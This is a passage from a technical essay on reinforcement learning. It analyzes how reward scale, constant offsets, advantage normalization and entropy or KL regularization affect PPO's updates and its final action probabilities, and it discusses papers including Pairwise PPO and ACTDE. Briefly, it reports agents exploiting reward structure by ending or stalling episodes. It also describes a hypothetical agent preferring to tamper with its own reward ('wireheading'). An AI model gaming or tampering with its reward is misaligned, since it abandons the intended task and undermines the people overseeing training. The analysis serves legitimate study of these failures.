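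This cancellation works only if the unit of reward stays constant. If rewards suddenly become ten times as large during training and gradient clipping is off, Adam's updates are temporarily too large. At its usual settings, its running average of the gradient adjusts within a few dozen steps, but its running average of the squared gradient takes thousands. If the gradient is otherwise steady, updates are about five times their normal size after 20 steps, three times after 100, and 1.25 times after 1,000. Advantage normalization would prevent this, provided that the critic had adjusted to the new unit.

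Adam also rescales each parameter's update separately, which can remove some of the ratios that normalization keeps. If the actor were a lookup table with separate parameters for X and Y, Adam would take steps of similar size in both states, even though X's gradients were 100 times as large. In a neural network, the two states share most parameters, so the larger gap still dominates the direction of the update.

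The whole loss still depends on the unit of reward. Without normalization, changing the unit alters the balance between the reward and the terms that don't scale with it, such as the entropy bonus or the penalty that language-model training often uses to keep the policy close to a reference model.

### Why a constant reward per step is different when episodes can end

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the advantages. Höftmann and colleagues prove this by showing that raising every reward by $(1-\gamma)c$ raises every state value and action-value by $c$, so their differences stay the same.

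When episodes can end, the player collects the extra points only until the end. With $N$ steps left and a constant $k$ per step, the value rises by

$$k\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}) = k\,\frac{1 - \gamma^N}{1 - \gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 1$, adding $k$ to every reward raises the return by 18.2 points with 20 steps left and by 1 point with one step left. Since the player's actions affect how many steps are left, the constant changes the differences in expected return between actions.

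Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a goal 20 steps away. It can also fall over at once, which ends the episode after one step, or stand still until a time limit of 1,000 steps. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Reward added per step | Walk to the goal | Fall over at once | Stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | 30 | 1 | 1,000 |
| −1 | −10 | −1 | −1,000 |

With +1 per step, standing still is best by a wide margin, while with −1 per step, falling over immediately is best. Advantage normalization can't undo this because it subtracts the same number from all the advantages after the critic has made its predictions, and by then the constant has already changed which action has the larger advantage. The −1 turns a 10-point gap in favor of walking into a 9-point gap in favor of falling.

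Experiments have found both effects. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) studied agents whose rewards come from a classifier that judges how closely they resemble an expert. Depending on the formula, these rewards are always positive or always negative. With positive rewards, the agents failed in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked better in mazes where an episode could end early only through success. In GoToDoor, a task where episodes can end early in several ways, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes than agents with neutral rewards but succeeded less often. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same problem in a simulated pendulum task that gives a penalty at each step and ends if the pendulum swings too far. Stopping early created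 a local optimum in which the controller swung the pendulum out of bounds to avoid further penalties.

The usual remedy is a constant bonus for each step the agent survives. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker and excluded the bonus when measuring performance. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus, the agent had trouble discovering a basic walk, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task. The experiment used TD3, another actor-critic algorithm, so the best value may not carry over to PPO, but the incentive comes from the reward function and applies to any algorithm that maximizes return. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, also adds a constant positive reward at every step to discourage early termination.

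A per-step bonus does not change the best policy if the longest episode is also the most successful one. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) analyzes a memory task in which the agent has to repeat a sequence of tokens and its first error ends the episode. The agent can extend the episode only by answering correctly, so a non-negative bonus that depends on what the agent has observed leaves the best policies unchanged. If the task rewards only a complete sequence of $k$ tokens, the proof also requires a discount factor above $(k-1)/k$.

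Reward scaling does not subtract the mean, as *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) also notes. A good reason for this is that subtracting it would change the relative returns of episodes that end at different times. Suppose a pole-balancing task gives 1 point for every step until the pole falls. Without discounting, a 500-step episode is worth 50 times as much as a 10-step episode, and dividing the rewards by any positive number preserves that ratio. Subtracting the mean reward of 1 would make every reward 0, so the two episodes would be worth the same. In tasks with varied rewards, subtracting the mean would add a penalty or bonus to every step, and its size would drift as the running mean changed.

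The same problem arises when developers learn a reward function from people's judgments. Often, people compare two short clips of behavior of equal length, and the learning algorithm assumes they tend to prefer the clip with more total reward. Adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally, so the comparisons can't determine the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that if episodes from the same state can have different lengths, this method may not recover a reward function with the right best policies, even with unlimited comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a related problem with a learned advantage function. Adding a constant to it doesn't change which action has the highest advantage, but if a developer then trains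 on it as if it were the reward, the constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. The paper suggests treating a finished episode as an endless series of further steps with a reward of 0, which determines the constant.

### Reward functions with the same best policies

We can see these cases as instances of a general result. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can add a certain kind of bonus to any reward function without changing the best policies. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to each state and pays the player for changes in it:

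$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential-based reward shaping*. Over an episode of $N$ steps, nearly all the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The player can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$, because the episode starts in $s_0$. The term $\gamma^N \Phi(s_N)$ fades to 0 in an endless task with $\gamma < 1$ and bounded potentials. In an episode that ends, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies it as the term that can change the best policy, since it depends on the final state. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) explains that the player's actions can influence this state, so the player may steer toward an ending with a high potential. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the potential of every terminal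 state as 0. The state value and action-values in each state then fall by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages stay the same. The modified game behind generalized advantage estimation is an example, with the critic's prediction as the potential.

By this result, a constant bonus per step is harmless in an endless task. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a potential of −100 in every state adds $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ point per step, so a bonus of 1 is potential-based shaping. If episodes can end, the terminal state must have a potential of 0, and the final step has to add 100 points instead of 1. This makes up for the bonuses the player would have received if the task had continued. A survival bonus doesn't include this final reward, so the player has a reason to avoid the end.

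Skalse and colleagues then ask the reverse question of how much a perfectly known policy or value function would tell us about the reward behind it. They start from a fixed environment and a known discount factor, and they find exactly which changes to the reward leave each object the same. One change appears throughout. If an action can lead to several next states, the designer can move reward between those outcomes as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Apart from this, their results for four objects are:

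| Object known exactly | Reward changes that leave it the same | Level | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-values of a policy | none | kept | kept |
| Softmax policy based on the best policy's advantages, with a known temperature | potential-based shaping | lost | kept |
| Preferences between gambles over whole episodes | shaping with an equal potential in all starting states, multiplication by a positive number, changes to unreachable transitions | lost, except for differences between starting states | lost |
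| Set of all optimal policies | any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | lost | lost |

The temperature in the second row sets how strongly the probabilities follow the advantages. The unit can be recovered from such a policy only because the temperature is known, since multiplying the rewards by ten and adjusting the temperature to match would give the same probabilities. PPO's critic belongs near the first row because its predictions are in points. Exact advantages lose the level but keep the unit, which normalization then removes.

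These results assume a finite environment and exact knowledge, and PPO has neither. Skalse and colleagues also point out that a reinforcement learning algorithm may not find the best policy, so preserving the ranking of all policies may be safer than preserving only which ones are best. Potential-based shaping preserves the full ranking because it changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. Some other changes in the last row of the table keep the best actions but alter the gaps between actions or the ranking of mediocre policies. PPO could train differently under such a reward and end up with a different policy.

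The theory also limits what we can infer about new situations. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), potential-based shaping preserves the best policies whatever the environment's dynamics and starting states, but this covers a new situation only if the shaping applies there too. Adding 100 points to every lever in the two-room game is potential-based shaping when $\gamma = 1$, with a potential of −100 in the hall and both rooms. The best policy doesn't change if the lever under the sign also pays 100 points more, but it can change if that lever still pays exactly 5 points. Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action is riskier still. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only in this way in one environment can differ almost arbitrarily in another, wherever the second environment's transitions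 are different, even though an actor trained in the first would have the same best policies under both.

### The Pairwise PPO objection

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO in practice isn't invariant to reward shifts that carry no information about people's preferences. They consider language models trained with a learned reward model. People choose between two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score answers so that the difference in scores predicts the choice. Adding the same number $\delta(x)$ to the scores of all answers to prompt $x$ leaves these predictions unchanged, so two equally good reward models can differ by an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

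For single-token answers, the advantage is the answer's score minus the critic's prediction for the prompt. Adding $\delta(x)$ to the score leaves the advantage unchanged only if the critic's prediction also rises by $\delta(x)$. Wu and colleagues point out that a critic with the same starting parameters makes the same first predictions under the original and shifted reward models, so the same batch gives different policy updates. Their theorem states non-invariance "given the same initialization of V".

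The condition also shows when the difference disappears. With $\gamma = 1$, the offset is potential-based shaping, with a potential of $-\delta(x)$ until the answer ends and 0 afterwards. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on reconstructing the prompts behind generated images, proves that PPO with generalized advantage estimation makes identical updates under shaped rewards if the critic shifts by minus the potential, which here is $\delta(x)$. Both results are correct, but this one applies once the critic has learned the offset, and the other applies before then. The practical concern is how much damage the offset does before the critic learns it.

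For one-token answers, an offset that the critic hasn't learned doesn't change the first gradient step on average, because the offset depends only on the prompt and the baseline identity therefore applies. In the poor state, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a critic that predicts 0.5, an offset of 10 changes the advantages from +0.5 and −0.5 to +10.5 and +9.5. The pushes on the red logit's lead become +5.25 and −4.75, which still average +0.25. But their standard deviation rises from 0 to 5, so the actor needs many more samples to find the right direction.

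With clipping, the offset no longer cancels exactly in later steps, because the clipping limits depend on the sign of the advantage. Suppose the actor already picks red with probability 0.9. With an accurate critic, the advantages are +0.1 for red and −0.9 for blue, and blue's term goes flat once its probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.08. The slope toward red then drops from 1 to 0.1. With an offset of 10, both advantages are positive. Clipping sets no lower limit on the probability ratio when the advantage is positive, so blue's term never goes flat as its probability falls, and the slope stays at 1.

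Longer answers introduce a bias even before clipping. Wu and colleagues show in their proof that the offset is added to each token's advantage after being multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ raised to a power, and that this power increases with the token's distance from the end of the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda = 0.95$ and an offset of 5, the token that ends the answer gets an extra 5, while a token followed by 20 more gets an extra $5 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 1.8$. Until the critic adjusts to the offset, a positive offset favors shorter answers and a negative one favors longer answers. If $\lambda$ is also 1, every token gets the same extra amount and this bias disappears.

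Advantage normalization helps only if all prompts have the same offset. For one-token answers, subtracting the batch mean then removes it completely. If prompt P has an offset of +10 and prompt Q has an offset of −10, the four advantages are 10.5, 9.5, −9.5 and −10.5. Their standard deviation is about 10, so they normalize to 1.05, 0.95, −0.95 and −1.05. The gap between the better and worse answer to each prompt is now 0.1, compared with 2 without the offsets. Subtracting each prompt's own mean would solve this problem, since *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) notes that centering within a group removes that group's offset exactly.

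How long the critic takes to catch up depends on the implementation. With the official code's value-loss clipping at 0.2, a critic that starts 10 points too low takes about 50 updates. Large value errors can hurt the policy. On the simulated robot Hopper, Wang and colleagues found that PPO made large value errors and failed to find a good policy when each gradient step used the whole batch instead of minibatches. That change gives both the critic and the actor fewer steps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

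P3O, Wu and colleagues' alternative to PPO, avoids a critic by sampling two answers to each prompt and weighting the update by the difference between their scores, which cancels any offset they share. On a dataset of questions to a chatbot, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57% of comparisons. But P3O also clips differently and scores whole answers instead of individual tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from ignoring the offset. A direct test would train PPO twice on the same reward model, once with an offset added to the scores.

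Wu and colleagues' proof assumes that the actor and critic have separate parameters. If they share layers, the hidden activations could still encode the offset when the advantages no longer depend on it, even though the offset is irrelevant to which answer people prefer.

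## Working out what units the action probabilities are in

Advantage normalization removes the unit of reward from each batch, but the trained actor's probabilities can still reveal it. Those probabilities result from thousands of updates, so what they reveal depends on where the updates stop changing them. We can calculate that point exactly for a choice between two actions.

Suppose the better action yields $d$ more points than the worse one. The actor picks the better action with probability $p$, and $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the logit gap, the better action's logit minus the worse one's. The probabilities contain information about points only if training makes $z$ depend on $d$.

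### No regularizer: the gap keeps growing

With an accurate critic, the better action has an advantage of $(1-p)d$ and the worse one $-pd$. Sampling the better action raises $z$ by $1-p$ per unit of weight, and sampling the worse one lowers it by $p$. The average push on $z$, which the lever example gave for $p = 0.5$, is

$$p\,(1-p)\,(1-p)d \;+\; (1-p)\,(-p)\,(-pd) \;=\; p(1-p)\,d$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1, so the logit gap $z$ grows without limit whether $d$ is 100 points or 0.001. Its growth slows as the policy becomes more certain, because $p(1-p)$ shrinks. For small plain gradient steps starting from equal action probabilities, $2z + 2\sinh z = dT$, where $T$ is the learning rate times the number of updates. At $T = 100$, a reward gap of 1 gives a logit gap of 4.5, a reward gap of 10 gives 6.9, and a reward gap of 100 gives 9.2. Training ten times as long has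 the same effect as making the reward gap ten times as large, so we can't tell from the probabilities alone which happened.

PPO's clipping can hide $d$ even more thoroughly. If every update continues until clipping stops it, the worse action's probability falls by a fifth each time, so the logit gap rises by at least 0.22 per update, however large $d$ is. Some versions of PPO replace clipping with a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) shows that the exact solution of one such update multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its advantage divided by the penalty weight $\beta$, and renormalizes. The gap then rises by $d/\beta$ per update, so its growth depends on the unit, but it still keeps growing.

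An actor with no regularizer may not even rank the actions correctly. Hsu and colleagues built a one-state task with 100 actions, in which one action paid about 1, nearly half paid about 0.5, and the rest paid about 0. Clipped PPO got stuck on the 0.5 actions in around half of its runs. After 50 iterations, the probability of the best action was either at least 95% or at most 5%. When a batch doesn't include the best action, the update makes the 0.5 actions more likely, which makes later batches less likely to include the best one.

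Policies trained on discrete actions with Stable-Baselines3's default settings, which include no entropy bonus, belong to this case.

### A separate entropy bonus with raw advantages

Now add an entropy bonus with weight $t$ to the loss. The entropy of the two-action policy changes with $z$ at the rate $-p(1-p)z$, so the average push becomes

$$p(1-p)\,(d - t z)$$

The push is positive when $z$ is below $d/t$ and negative when it is above, so $z$ settles at $d/t$. With a reward gap $d$ of 0.03 and an entropy weight $t$ of 0.01, $z$ settles at 3, which makes the better action 95% likely. If the rewards are multiplied by ten, $z$ settles at 30. Anyone who knows $t$ can multiply it by the settled $z$ to recover the reward gap, since 0.01 × 3 = 0.03.

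O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, proved the general version for a policy stored as a lookup table, with any number of states and actions. Where the regularized gradient vanishes,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A^\pi(s,a)}{t} - H^\pi(s)\right)$$

where $A^\pi$ is the advantage and $H^\pi(s)$ is the policy's entropy in that state. The logits therefore equal the action-values divided by $t$, plus a constant for each state that we can't determine from the probabilities. As with the softmax policies that Skalse and colleagues analyzed, the unit of reward is recoverable and the level isn't.

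In the two-room game, an entropy weight of 1 gives a logit gap of 2 between the levers in both rooms, so the player pulls red 88% of the time in each. In the hall, the north door leads to a room with a value of 9.76 under this policy, and the south door leads to one with a value of 1.76. The logit gap between the doors settles at 8, so you can work out the difference between the rooms' values from the hall's probabilities, but not the values themselves.

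O'Donoghue and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. Their algorithm, PGQL, estimates action-values from the policy's log-probabilities and takes the missing level from the critic. It then improves these estimates with Q-learning, a method that learns action-values directly. On the full suite of Atari games, PGQL scored higher than both Q-learning and A3C, an actor-critic method. This suggests that a trained network's log-probabilities can serve as usable estimates of action-values, even though the formula is only approximate for a neural network.

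Training can also be too short to reach the settling point. At an entropy weight of 0.01, a reward gap of 1 point corresponds to a logit gap of 100. With the plain gradient steps used above, reaching a logit gap of 10 takes a $T$ of about 22,000, and reaching 100 would take about $10^{43}$. Adam gets further because it enlarges small gradients, but if the logit gap is still growing when training stops, its size depends on how long training ran as well as on $d$. At this weight, we can expect to recover reward gaps of a few hundredths of a point, but not gaps of several points.

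### Normalized advantages measure the gap against noise

Advantage normalization divides the reward term by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the advantages but leaves the entropy bonus alone. Subtracting the batch mean has no effect on the average push, by the baseline identity, so with large batches the gap settles at

$$z = \frac{d}{t\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + d^2\,p(1-p)$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the advantage estimates, which comes from random rewards, chance events later in the episode, and the critic's errors. The second term is the variance from the actor's choice of action, since the advantage is $(1-p)d$ with probability $p$ and $-pd$ otherwise.

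Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the reward gap is 0.03 and the entropy weight is 0.01. With normalized advantages, the logit gap settles at about 3, as it did with raw advantages. Multiplying every reward by ten no longer changes the probabilities, because the noise grows as much as the reward gap. Doubling the noise halves the logit gap to 1.5, and the better action's probability falls from 95% to 82%, although its average reward is still 0.03 points higher. The probabilities now depend on how large the reward gap is compared with the noise.

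Normalization still keeps the ratios between reward gaps, so if the policy settles at all, the logit gap in the hall of the two-room game would be four times the logit gap between the levers. If the code computes $\sigma$ separately for each prompt, as in GRPO, even these ratios can be lost.

To convert logits to points, an observer who knows $t$ must also know $\sigma$ near the end of training, and $\sigma$ can change a lot. Hsu and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the advantages dropped quickly and then flattened on some simulated robot tasks, and rose gradually on others. With a fixed entropy weight, one logit therefore represents a different number of points early and late in training.

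Developers often want this independence from the unit. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning (2024)* mentions the claim that normalization makes it easier to find one entropy weight that works across many environments. The formula supports this claim for environments that differ only in their unit of reward, but it also shows that policies would still settle at different probabilities in environments with different amounts of noise.

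Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, object that normalizing advantages fixes the emphasis on return relative to entropy, whether or not the agent can reach any reward. When rewards are rare, normalization mostly amplifies noise, which can outweigh the entropy bonus and stall exploration. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, instead divides advantages by $\max(1, S)$, where $S$ is a moving average of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns. The gap then settles at $d/(t\max(1,S))$.

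DreamerV3 divides returns by their span only when it exceeds 1 point, and uses an entropy weight of 0.0003. If the reward gap is 0.001 and the returns span 0.5 points, the divisor is 1 and the logit gap settles at 3.3. If we multiply all rewards by 100, the divisor becomes 50 and the logit gap settles at 6.7. Multiplying by another ten leaves it at 6.7. The unit affects the probabilities only while the returns span less than 1 point. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks (2023)* applies the same rule to PPO's advantages, scaling them only when the range of returns exceeds 1, to avoid enlarging errors in small advantages.

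### When there is no noise

If $s = 0$, then $\sigma = d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and $d$ cancels from the settling condition:

$$z\sqrt{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{t}$$

A reward gap of 0.001 points and one of 1,000 points now lead to the same policy. The left side of the equation has a maximum of 0.663, at $z = 2.4$, where the better action has a probability of 92%. An entropy weight below $1/0.663 \approx 1.5$ therefore can't keep the policy at any mixture of the two actions, and the better action's probability moves toward 1. The usual weight of 0.01 is about 150 times smaller than this threshold.

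With a larger weight, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. At $t = 2$, a policy that starts near a 50% probability of the better action settles at 76%, while one that starts above 98.6% keeps increasing that probability.

These results assume very large batches. With minibatches of 64, there is a settling point even at small weights, but it is at about $7.9/t$. At the usual weight that is 794, which is far too large to reach. This settling point doesn't depend on $d$ either.

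### What normalization does to a nearly deterministic policy

Suppose the actor picks the better action 99% of the time and the rewards have no noise. About 53% of minibatches of 64 contain only the better action. Within each of these, the advantages are all equal and normalize to 0. If a minibatch contains the worse action once, that action's normalized advantage is −7.9, and the other 63 actions get +0.13 each. These numbers are the same whether the worse action earns 1 point less or a thousandth of a point less.

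With raw advantages, the average push is $p(1-p)d$, which shrinks as the policy becomes certain. Over large batches, the normalized push is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which shrinks much more slowly. At $p = 0.99$ and $d = 0.01$, the normalized push is about a thousand times the raw one. Some of this difference is only a change in step size, which Adam would partly cancel. But the ratio between the two pushes grows as the policy becomes more certain, so normalization also changes how training ends.

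If a minibatch contains only the better action and its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.01 points, the advantages are entirely noise, and normalization multiplies them by 100.

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, saw this pattern when they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so that training should reach nearly full reward. With normalization, the range of the advantages was large and kept growing as the policy neared the optimum, while without it the range stayed small and stable. Normalized advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, so a growing range means that a few extreme values were becoming more extreme, as in the example of the single worse action. Both versions reached similar reward on the training problems, but the one without normalization did better on problems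 from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

When Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 40,000 problems, the advantages grew less than before and removing normalization brought only a modest gain. They suggest training hadn't fully converged. That fits the arithmetic, since the effect depends on the policy being nearly certain. They measured advantages and test scores but didn't compare logit gaps with reward gaps, so the experiment supports the account of the training signal but doesn't test the settling points.

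### A penalty inside the reward keeps the units

The penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model, often a copy from before reinforcement learning, is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the model's probabilities and the reference's. Much language-model training subtracts this penalty from the reward:

$$r'(a) = r(a) - t\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

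If the reference model's logit gap is $z_{\text{ref}}$, the gap between the penalized rewards is $d - t(z - z_{\text{ref}})$, and the average push with normalized advantages is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma}\,\big[\,d - t\,(z - z_{\text{ref}})\,\big]$$

Normalization now divides the reward and the penalty by the same number. This affects how fast the gap moves but not its final value, $z = z_{\text{ref}} + d/t$. Advantage normalization therefore doesn't remove the unit of reward from this policy, even though every batch of advantages has a standard deviation of 1.

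The result agrees with a known formula. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, prove that the best policy for this objective in a one-step choice is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp(r(a)/t)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a')\,\exp(r(a')/t)}$$

Rescaling the rewards can eliminate the temperature $t$, so here too an observer needs to know $t$ to express the reward gaps in points.

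Suppose the penalty weight is 0.1 and a reward model scores two answers at 1.0 and 0.6. If the reference model produces them equally often, their log-odds settle at 4, which makes the better answer about 55 times as likely as the other. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, but doubling both scores raises the log-odds to 8.

Only a penalty that passes through the normalization has this property. If the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, the gap settles at $z_{\text{ref}} + d/(t\sigma)$, and the probabilities again measure reward relative to noise. Two training runs with the same reward model, penalty weight and normalization can therefore end with probabilities in different units if their code applies the penalty in different places.

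Schulman and colleagues compared the two placements in their soft Q-learning paper because a separate penalty covers only the current step, whereas penalties in the return also make the policy account for later ones. On Atari games, with raw advantages and three runs per condition, including the penalties in the return worked as well or possibly better. But their formula still keeps the current step's penalty as a separate term, so normalizing only the advantages would rescale the later penalties but not the current one. The language-model version avoids this by subtracting each token's penalty from that token's reward.

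An entropy bonus inside the reward also differs from a KL penalty against a uniform reference by a constant at every step, $t$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. The constant doesn't affect a one-step choice, but like any reward per step, it can favor longer episodes. In a test with a form of Q-learning, Schulman and colleagues found that the entropy version did somewhat better than the standard algorithm and the KL version did worse. They attributed the difference to the constant, but they ran each version only twice per game.

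Rescaling the rewards before the code subtracts the penalty does change the settling point. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I (2023)* describes normalizing PPO's advantages in each minibatch, but recommends controlling instability at the reward level and considers normalizing and clipping rewards. If the code subtracts the penalty after these steps, the probabilities reflect gaps between the processed scores. Two answers that both score above the clipping limit then have a gap of 0, however different their original scores were.

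The normalized version also does not settle easily. Without noise, the penalized advantages shrink to 0 at the settling point, but normalization enlarges whatever remains. The push therefore keeps a size of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and only changes sign, so the logit gap jumps back and forth across the settling point. Noise in the rewards smooths this out, and a falling learning rate makes the jumps smaller.

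The table uses a reward gap of 0.03, noise of 1 point and $t = 0.01$. Where there is a reference, it is uniform. Multiplying the rewards by ten also multiplies the noise by ten.

| Setup | Where the logit gap settles | Starting case | Rewards ×10 | Noise ×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | nowhere | keeps growing | keeps growing | keeps growing |
| Separate entropy bonus, raw advantages | $d/t$ | 3 | 30 | 3 |
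| Separate entropy bonus, normalized advantages | $d/(t\sigma)$ | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| KL penalty inside the reward, normalized advantages | $z_{\text{ref}} + d/t$ | 3 | 30 | 3 |

### Changing the advantage so that logits converge to reward

A different proposal would make the logits converge without a regularizer. Turner and Einhorn argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that the usual advantage lets a policy receive unlimited reinforcement from one kind of event. This can cause mode collapse, in which the policy concentrates on very few outputs.

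In their example, a model completes the sentence "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The critic starts at 0 and jumps to the latest reward after each try, and the update adds the advantage to the sampled word's logit. The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises that word's probability from 50% to 73%. If the model then samples "party", the advantage is −0.5 because the critic now predicts 1, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. The critic then predicts 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5 and the word's probability reaches 88%. This cycle repeats for as long as training continues.

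Turner and Einhorn replace the baseline. Their action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE) subtracts the critic's prediction for the action actually taken:

$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)$$

Under ACTDE, once the critic has learned that "wedding" gets a reward of 1, sampling "wedding" again no longer changes the policy. In the example, the logits stop at 1 and 0.5, which gives "wedding" a probability of about 62%. For rewards of 10 and 11, the policy settles at 27% and 73%, while ordinary PPO keeps moving toward the second action. ACTDE's baseline depends on the action, so the baseline identity doesn't apply, and ACTDE changes both the average gradient and the policy that training leads to.

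The logits stop changing when the critic's estimates do, because the same prediction errors drive both. Each error moves the critic's estimate by the critic's learning rate $\alpha$ times the error, and the action's logit by the actor's learning rate $\eta$ times the error. The total change in the logit is therefore $\eta/\alpha$ times the total change in the estimate. With both rates at 1, the gap between the logits equals the reward gap. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.1 would turn rewards of 10 and 11 into a logit gap of 10, which gives the second action a probability of 99.995%. The ratio of the two learning rates sets the scale of the logits, as the entropy weight did before.

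The unit of reward therefore affects the final action probabilities. Turner and Einhorn note that multiplying all rewards by a positive number raises each probability to that power before renormalizing. Doubling rewards of 10 and 11 would change the probabilities from 27% and 73% to 12% and 88%. Adding a constant to every reward leaves them unchanged.

A finite logit gap can still be enormous. Turner and Einhorn discuss an agent that gets 10 points for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading (tampering with its own reward). They say ACTDE would settle at a probability of about 0.02% for pizza. But a reward gap of 90 implies a probability of about $10^{-39}$, even if the two actions start out equally likely, which in practice is complete collapse.

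The exact match between logits and rewards also depends on the simplified update, which changes only the sampled action's logit. A true policy gradient also lowers the other action's logit. If we rerun the wedding example with that gradient and learning rates of 1, "wedding" ends at 57% if it is sampled first and at 68% if "party" is. The updates still stop, but the final probabilities depend on the order in which the actions are sampled.

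#### The prisoner's dilemma test

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a small three-layer transformer with two possible outputs, cooperate and defect. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward was 0.5 for cooperating twice, 2 for defecting after cooperating, −0.74 for defecting twice and −1.76 for cooperating after defecting. Alternating between the two moves gave the highest discounted return.

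PPO immediately learned to alternate. ACTDE never collapsed onto a pure strategy, but its results varied between trials. The ACTDE model alternated with high probability at first, then drifted over thousands of epochs toward either a softmax over returns or a uniform policy. After a trial with different rewards, Turner and Einhorn leaned toward the uniform explanation. A uniform policy would contain no information about reward, so this test doesn't confirm that ACTDE's logits converge to reward in a neural network.

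The results were also sensitive to whitening, another name for advantage normalization, as the argument above gives us reason to expect. The logits stop changing because the prediction errors shrink as the critic learns. Whitening divides the errors by their standard deviation, which enlarges them again, so the total change in a logit no longer equals the change in the critic's estimate. The results also depended on the loss function for the value output and on whether the value and action-value outputs were detached, so we can't tell from this test how much whitening contributed. Einhorn also built a version for pretrained language models playing text adventures, but the models didn't learn to play, so he couldn't compare the algorithms there.

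#### What the commenters disputed

One commenter attributed the oscillation in the wedding example to the learning rate. The advantage as defined doesn't oscillate, but an estimate of it can if the critic moves all the way to each new reward. The commenter added that a similar failure is possible at any constant learning rate and that oscillating estimates don't cause mode collapse. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even at a constant learning rate, so he still thought the oscillation caused the collapse in the toy example.

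In the unregularized case, if the critic is exact and doesn't oscillate, the advantage of "wedding" is $0.5(1-p)$. This stays positive until $p$ reaches 1, so the logits still grow without limit. The commenter is therefore right that collapse doesn't require oscillation, and Turner is right that the usual advantage never stops increasing the logits. For the same reason, decaying the critic's learning rate wouldn't be enough to stop the growth, although Turner suggests in a footnote that a decaying schedule probably would.

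Another commenter saw insufficient exploration as the main problem, which fits the 100-action experiment by Hsu and colleagues. A third pointed to entropy and KL regularization, for which the best policies are well understood. For rewards of 10 and 11, a policy trained on raw advantages with an entropy bonus of weight 1 also settles at 27% and 73%, so ACTDE's result in this example isn't new. Someone asked whether ACTDE amounts to training a layer to predict rewards and then sampling from those predictions. Turner agreed that it does for a lookup table with a uniform starting policy.

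The commenters also questioned whether the probabilities should depend on reward in this way. One described a warehouse robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a coworker. If the logits equal the rewards, the robot chooses the dangerous action about once in 24,000 choices. Doubling both rewards would reduce this to about once in 600 million, although it wouldn't change which action is better or the ratio between the rewards.

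## How subtraction and rescaling change learning from finite samples

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, but PPO estimates that gradient from a finite sample of the actor's actions. The baseline can change this estimate, and each update changes which actions the actor samples next. Subtracting a baseline can therefore affect which policy training reaches and which facts about the state that policy uses.

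### A low baseline reinforces whatever the policy tries

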